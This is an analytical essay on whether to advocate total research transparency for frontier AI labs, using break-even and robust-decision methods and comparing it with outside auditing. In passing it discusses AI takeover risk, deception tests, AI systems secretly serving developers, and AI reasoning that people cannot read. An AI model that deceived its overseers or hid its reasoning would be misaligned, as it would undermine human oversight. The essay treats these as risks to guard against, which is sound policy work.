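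The objection is strongest against the estimates of outcomes. Lifland's 72% and 25% concern an event with no precedent, and the authors' figures for Plan D differ by 45 points. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* gives a reason to expect such differences to last. With asteroids, observations eventually outweigh a forecaster's initial assumptions, but there are no comparable data on AI takeovers.

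The odds that a government adopts total research transparency are somewhat better grounded, because forecasters can compare it with past disclosure laws and build a track record by forecasting AI laws. Telling a 5% success rate from a 15% one takes about fifty independent questions, which is a lot for AI policy but far fewer than a hundred million.

Someone sceptical about AI takeover would get a much smaller result from the same formula. To take invented figures, suppose the sceptic puts the risk at 0.5% under Plan D and 0.1% under Plan A. Moving one percentage point of probability from D to A then cuts the risk by 0.004 percentage points, less than a hundredth of the reduction on Lifland's estimates. Work on the odds of total research transparency could not close that gap.

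### What a choice implies

The usual reply is that choosing where to put effort implies probabilities even if nobody states them. Suppose a foundation can pay either an engineer who would improve Plan A's outcome by five points or a researcher who would improve Plan D's by one. If Plan D has a 40% chance, the researcher's work is worth 0.4 points in expectation. The engineer's work would be worth the same if Plan A had an 8% chance, since 0.08 × 5 = 0.4. A foundation that cares only about avoiding takeover and chooses the researcher is therefore acting as if Plan A's probability is below 8%.

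But the choice implies only a limit on Plan A's probability, since it would make equal sense to someone who gives the plan 7% and someone who gives it 0.1%. And a probability implied by a decision isn't necessarily well supported, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint. They accept that people can in principle assign probabilities to unique events, but they argue that the existing estimates for AI catastrophe lack support.

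Doubt about the numbers also doesn't justify leaving things as they are. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commented under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident about whether a restriction would raise or lower it. They partly answer this by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom, a principle about the use of state power that people can accept without agreeing on any forecast. Supporters of total research transparency would carry that burden, because it would compel companies to give up valuable secrets.

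### Ranges and break-even points

A decision-maker often needs to know only whether a probability is likely to be above or below the point at which two options are equally good. Break-even analysis finds that point. The White House budget office recommended the method to American regulators in 2003 for benefits they couldn't measure. Regulators were to work out how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost, then judge whether it was plausibly that large.

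The table below compares the engineer's five-point improvement to Plan A with three possible improvements to Plan D, which again has a 40% chance.

| Improvement to Plan D's outcome | Value | Odds of Plan A at which the engineer's work is equally good | Better choice if the odds are 3–15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 0.08 points | 1.6% | Plan A |
| 1 point | 0.4 points | 8% | Depends on the odds |
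| 5 points | 2 points | 40% | Plan D |

In two of the three cases, the lowest and highest estimates of Plan A's odds in *AI 2040* lead to the same choice. In those cases, people who disagree about the odds could stop arguing and spend the time on something else. Sunstein (2016), a legal scholar, describes a similar situation with the discount rate, which determines how much less a future benefit counts than an immediate one. The choice of rate decides the outcome only for the regulations that pass a cost-benefit test at a low rate and fail at a high one.

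But the engineer's estimate of five points is as much a guess as the odds. If the true figure is two points, the break-even probability in the middle row rises from 8% to 20%, above every author's estimate. So a break-even calculation should give a range for each uncertain number. A foundation in this position might learn more by asking three engineers what the databases would achieve than by commissioning another forecast of Plan A.

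### Robust decision making

Break-even points become hard to use when several numbers are in doubt at once. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation proposed an alternative, now known as robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start by testing a few possible strategies against many plausible futures, without first deciding how likely each future is. They look for the conditions in which a promising strategy does badly, change the strategy to cope with them, and test it again. They aim for a strategy that does reasonably well in most of the futures, even if it is the best in none.

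A common measure of "reasonably well" is regret, the difference between what a strategy achieves in some future and what the best available strategy would have achieved there. Suppose the foundation now has three projects to choose from (the point values are invented). The first improves monitoring inside racing companies and adds one point to Plan D's outcome. The second is the engineer's design for Plan A, which adds five points to that plan's outcome. The third is a better test for deception by AI systems, which adds 0.45 points on every path. The foundation considers two pairs of odds, a pessimistic pair and the pair Kokotajlo gave before revising them.

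| Project | Value if Plan A has 3% and Plan D 50% | Value if Plan A has 15% and Plan D 30% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for Plan D | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Design for Plan A | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Deception test | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The deception test is never the best project, but its largest regret is the smallest of the three. A foundation that can't choose between the two sets of odds therefore has a good reason to fund it. A foundation that is fairly sure Plan A has less than a 5% chance should still prefer monitoring if it thinks Plan D has a chance near 50%.

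Robust methods still require judgement. Someone has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, and a far-fetched one can determine the largest regret. If the foundation added a future in which Plan A has a 60% chance, the design project would easily come out best. Leaving that future out amounts to judging it very unlikely, which is a rough probability estimate.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also favour robust policies, which stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They call improving transparency "unconditionally helpful" for reducing risk and count transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes AI among their "no regret" policies.

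Incident reports and audits fit that description better than total research transparency. Publishing nearly all frontier research would cost companies a great deal even if no AI system came close to taking over. It would also spread powerful algorithms. Narayanan and Kapoor group open model releases with policies that would help if AI turns out to be a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Total research transparency without a slowdown would probably belong in that group. Plan A combines transparency with a slowdown partly for this reason, but a national law might bring the transparency without the slowdown.

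One commenter on *AI 2040* objects to the proposal because nobody can unpublish an algorithm. The commenter argues that when people are this unsure which policy is right, they should prefer plans they can amend later. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes a related point from Krier, an AI policy researcher, who says that governments usually draft strategies that leave them plenty of options rather than step-by-step plans. Plan A partly addresses this concern. Hamamoto reports that its designers would steer progress towards larger training runs and away from better algorithms, because a government can't withdraw an idea the way it can switch off a data centre.

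Secrecy can close off options as well. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under deep uncertainty, warns that delay carries its own risks. If companies automate AI research in secret in 2028, a government that asks to see the work in 2029 may have little time to act on what it finds. Filtered transparency is easier to adjust, since a government can begin with auditors and heavily redacted reports and release more later. This keeps total research transparency possible without anyone having to decide today whether its chance is 3% or 15%, but only if the auditors start early enough.

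## Advocating a measure thought unlikely

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra both want total research transparency but doubt that it will happen. Kokotajlo recommends it even though he thinks it is probably the least likely part of Plan A. Cotra, who works on outside auditing at METR, expects governments and companies to settle for outside auditing instead.

### Reasons to recommend it anyway

Kokotajlo's simplest reason is that a recommendation isn't a prediction. He told Axios, in a remark quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, that "it's still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen. But he also told 80,000 Hours that the authors considered only measures they could imagine governments adopting, then chose the best of those rather than the most likely.

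Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who gave the team feedback as it wrote the scenario, objects that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. Kokotajlo accepts that the team could have been clearer. He says everything in the scenario is a prediction of what would follow if governments carried out the main recommendations. Total research transparency is one of those recommendations, so its appearance in the scenario is not evidence that governments would choose it.

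Another reason is that what is politically possible changes. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz cites the lockdowns and huge cash payments of 2020, which hardly anyone had thought possible that January. Alexander adds Milton Friedman's point, in *Introducing Plan A*, that a crisis favours whoever already has a plausible plan. But officials would need to have heard of the measure before the crisis. Mowshowitz lists the five points he expects people to take from Plan A: slowing AI down, a deal with China, monitoring computing power, being able to destroy it, and how fast the world would change even so. Total research transparency isn't on the list, so someone may have to promote it separately.

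Kokotajlo also argues that planning is worthwhile even if nobody follows the plan. If the United States and China wanted a deal today, he says, inspectors could visit every data centre and check that the chips were switched off. Building new, transparent data centres would then take 6 to 18 months, while the existing ones earned nothing. If engineers had already developed kits that restrict a data centre to serving customers, the existing ones could keep running. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars.

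That is a good argument for building the kits but a weaker one for campaigning for total research transparency, because a deal that relied on auditors could use the same kits. Greenblatt similarly thinks Plan A as a whole is unlikely to happen but worth pushing for, partly because incomplete or badly executed versions would still help.

### Auditing as the fallback

Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. Thomas Larsen wrote in reply to a reader of *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that total research transparency is not a "load bearing part of Plan A" and would be harder to achieve than filtered transparency. Kokotajlo doesn't trust ordinary auditors. He told Lawfare that government regulators are only a few people, who may lack expertise or come under the influence of the companies they regulate.

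Cotra writes on Planned Obsolescence that METR's job is to build a prototype of the transparency system for "Plan A- or B+". Cotra most wants to expand embedded assessment, in which evaluators work inside a company. METR's first exercise of this kind involved a single employee, who for three weeks couldn't tell even his manager how it was going.

The table compares the two approaches. The judgements about auditing draw on arguments by Cotra and the AI Futures Project, but neither has published such a ranking.

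| Benefit of total research transparency | How much of it good auditing could provide |
|---|---|
| Checking that companies follow agreed rules | Most of it |
| Finding dangers that nobody thought to ask about | Some, if auditors can look around freely |
| Detecting AI systems trained to serve their developer's interests secretly | Some, unless the auditors share those interests |
| Letting outside scientists study the newest models | Little |
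| Removing the reward for developing secret algorithms | Almost none |

METR's own experience shows why the second row matters. Cotra writes that many new considerations came up once companies had finished redacting METR's first risk report and METR could consult more people. With total research transparency, outside scientists could have raised them from the first day, including researchers at rival companies, who Cotra thinks have the most relevant expertise and the best incentives to point out a competitor's mistakes.

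The last row is about incentives. Suppose a company could make its AI more capable by letting it reason in a form that people can't read. If rivals could copy the method at once, the company would have little reason to develop it. Under auditing, the company could keep the method from rivals, so it would have a reason to develop the method and persuade the auditors that it was safe.

Kokotajlo suggests a stricter kind of auditing as an alternative to publication. Chinese auditors would bring a device running Chinese AI systems into an American data centre. The systems would examine everything, report only whether anyone had broken the rules, and then be deleted. American auditors would do the same in China. Nobody has built this technology yet. Such audits would protect trade secrets far better than publication, but they wouldn't alert anyone to a danger the rules didn't cover.

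### The AI Futures Project's requests since July

The AI Futures Project has itself moved closer to auditing. Soon after releasing *AI 2040*, it responded to the AI employees' letter on pacing with a set of domestic proposals, which the team worked out in about a week. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the American government four options:

- a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable
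- minimum shares of computing power for serving customers and for published safety research
- a rule that companies may use only older AI models, perhaps at least nine months old, for AI research
- a limit on the risk of catastrophe that each company may create, as estimated by outside assessors

Transparency is most important in the second option. The suggested minimums are 70% of a company's computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would publish the results and code of that research, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. A regulator would not have to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that used the 25% to make its models more capable would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

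These minimums would leave 5% of computing power for private research. Five-sixths of the 30% not used to serve customers would therefore go to research that the public could largely see. The private 5% could still include the training runs and algorithms that give a company its lead, so this may fall well short of total research transparency. The AI Futures Project also wants to start with a safety minimum of only about 5%, then raise it if the rules work.

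The team warns in its proposals that too much transparency could make safety research less useful. If companies had to publish all the code from an experiment, they might avoid using the code behind their best models, and the experiment would reveal less about those models. The team suggests letting auditors approve further redactions case by case, which would restore some of the discretion that Kokotajlo distrusts.

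The team also says it seems less desirable for the United States to open all its research alone than as part of an international deal. A national law is one of the few routes to total research transparency without Plan A. The idea's best-known advocates are not currently asking for such a law, which is a reason to keep the estimated probability of that route low.

Other groups have asked for less. In a report that also responds to the employees' letter, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. Officials could do this without deciding whether companies should ever publish their algorithms.

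### Whether asking for more helps the fallback

A campaign for total research transparency could make auditing look moderate, or it could give opponents an extreme proposal to attack. Research on persuasion supports the first possibility in some settings. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and about 17% agreed. When the researchers first asked for two years of weekly volunteering, which everyone refused, 50% then agreed to the zoo trip.

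Part of that effect comes from one person making a concession to another, and politics doesn't always work that way. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg studied a case closer to politics in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). They described animal rights and climate movements to Americans and varied the radical members' demands and tactics. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, made the moderates look more reasonable and increased support for them. Radical demands alone didn't have this effect. The AI Futures Project combines an ambitious demand with ordinary tactics such as essays and interviews, so this experiment gives little reason to think its campaign will help auditors.

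The fallback can also weaken support for the ideal. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) found in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* that people were less willing to back a carbon tax when they could also choose a cheap nudge towards green energy. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. By that logic, METR could reduce support for total research transparency by making auditing look sufficient. Cotra already explains the limits of weaker measures, as the researchers did, by writing that anything less than full transparency would make it harder to know whether we can trust powerful AI systems.

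Reactions to Plan A give a little direct evidence about whether an ambitious request turns people against a modest one. The writer Ramez Naam calls the plan's proposals "profoundly authoritarian" but supports outside audits, the modest request. A senator who hears both requests from the same lobbyist might separate them less carefully. It may be best for different organisations to make the two requests, as the AI Futures Project and METR mostly did in July.

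### Whether a published probability changes the outcome

A low probability estimate can discourage the people whose work might have raised the probability. The best-known experiments on this effect concern elections. In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Westwood, Messing and Lelkes showed Americans forecasts of a hypothetical race. Participants who saw a candidate's chance of winning were more certain of the result than those who saw the equivalent forecast of vote shares. Some confused the chance of winning with the vote share. In a second experiment, participants had to pay to vote in a game, and they voted less when the forecast gave one side a large advantage.

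The result applies best to people who can each contribute only a little, such as an AI company employee deciding whether to sign a letter. If the employee reads that total research transparency has a 5% chance, signing may seem as pointless as voting in a lopsided election. The employee might also confuse a 5% chance of adoption with 5% support. The result applies less well to a president or the head of a frontier developer, who can change the odds directly. Elections also have a fixed date and two known sides, whereas campaigners for transparency can wait for a crisis and win over opponents.

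Discouraging news can motivate people. Before a 2016 protest march in Hong Kong, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues asked students how many others they expected to attend, then told some of them how many fellow students planned to go. *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019) reports that students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go, and those who learned it would be lower became more likely. Some supporters of transparency might likewise work harder if they thought few others would. This experiment did not test a forecast about a law many years away, so the size and even the direction of any effect on AI policy are uncertain.

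A forecast can still be accurate when people react to it, as the economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954. Suppose the true chance of total research transparency is 2% plus four-tenths of whatever probability a trusted forecaster publishes. (The figures are invented.) Publishing 15% makes the true chance 8%, and publishing 1% makes it 2.4%. The published figure matches the true chance only if

p = 0.02 + 0.4p,

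which gives p ≈ 3.3%. In this example even a strong reaction can't make an optimistic forecast come true, because the chance rises by less than half as much as the forecast.

Forecasters therefore shouldn't inflate their numbers to help a cause. They can instead publish conditional forecasts, such as 3% if no frontier developer supports the proposal and 12% if one does. Supporters could use those figures to see where their efforts might matter, which they couldn't do with a single estimate of 5%.

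### Whether total research transparency would be good

Some people who think total research transparency is unlikely also oppose it. Their most serious objection is that publishing algorithms would help rivals and covert AI projects run outside an agreement. The AI Futures Project accepts this drawback, but roughly guesses that about 70% of the leakage would happen even under filtered transparency.

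The authors think bad regulation is a greater danger than covert projects, and that public scrutiny would improve regulation. Alexander reports their estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, the runaway improvement the plan is meant to prevent. Kokotajlo also says that China is probably getting American algorithms already, because the companies' security is poor. That argument will weaken if security improves, which is an aim of Plan A.

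Disclosure also could not be reversed if the agreement collapsed. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, warns that the race would then be faster than before, because the world would have kept making AI chips while companies held back. Kokotajlo estimates that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times as fast. To guard against this, Plan A would let the United States and China destroy the data centres built under the deal, which would remove the extra chips but not the published algorithms. Developers might also use those algorithms to improve AI models whose weights are already public. Plan A favours larger training runs over new algorithms, which would limit the damage, but today's best algorithms would be public from the start.

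Krier, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that compulsory disclosure would weaken companies' incentive to develop better algorithms. The authors agree that it would, but call this "a feature, not a bug". Both sides may exaggerate the effect, since a company could still profit from using a new method first, even if rivals soon copied it.

Companies might also avoid safety research that could embarrass them, such as testing whether their models misbehave, because they couldn't hide the results. The AI Futures Project lists this among the proposal's disadvantages. Outsiders could buy computing time and run many of the tests themselves, but they might know less than the company's staff about where to look.

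Krier also calls the plan politically naive and doubts in particular that the Chinese government would let the public see what its regulators were doing. The authors answer that China is losing the current race, so it should want a deal. That gives China a reason to accept foreign inspectors, but not to show its own citizens how it regulates AI.

Ngo argues that Kokotajlo and his coauthors may strengthen the belief in a race with China by talking about it so much. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right, but that the team wanted to start from how policymakers already think. The race framing is especially awkward for transparency. An official who thinks of AI as a race will tend to see publishing American algorithms as giving up the lead, while one who fears losing control of AI may see it as a safety measure.

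### When each course makes sense

Suppose three people all give total research transparency a 5% chance. Each could spend a year campaigning for it, which would raise its chance by half a percentage point, or working on auditing, which would raise the chance of a strong auditing system by two points. These figures are invented too. Let the benefit of total research transparency be 100.

| View | Value of campaigning | Value of work on auditing | Sensible choice |
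|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing provides 60% of the benefit | 0.5 | 1.2 | Work on auditing |
| Auditing provides 20% of the benefit | 0.5 | 0.4 | Campaign for total research transparency |
| Total research transparency would do harm; auditing is worth 60 | Negative | 1.2 | Work on auditing, and perhaps oppose total research transparency |

The first two people would be indifferent if auditing provided 25% of the benefit. Kokotajlo is closer to the second row because he distrusts auditors, and the co-authors who thought auditing would probably be enough belong in the first. Naam might belong in the third row, where someone would do the same work whether they rejected Plan A or admired it.

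Which measure a group should advocate can depend on its skills and on timing. METR already has staff inside a frontier developer, so it can probably do more for auditing than a group known for writing scenarios. Auditing can also start before governments agree on anything, which matters if AI takes over AI research as soon as 2028. A campaign for total research transparency makes more sense for people who can reach the public or senior officials and who expect a crisis to change what is politically possible.

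The two kinds of work also overlap. Auditors who learn how to inspect a training run would be useful under either system, and a company that has given outsiders access once may find it harder to argue that access is impossible. But auditors who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to ask for more. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests that people who disagree about AI should agree in advance which events would justify a slowdown. Governments could do the same for transparency, for example by giving the public access to more research after a serious loss-of-control incident. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the promise, since AI developers have already crossed several supposed red lines.
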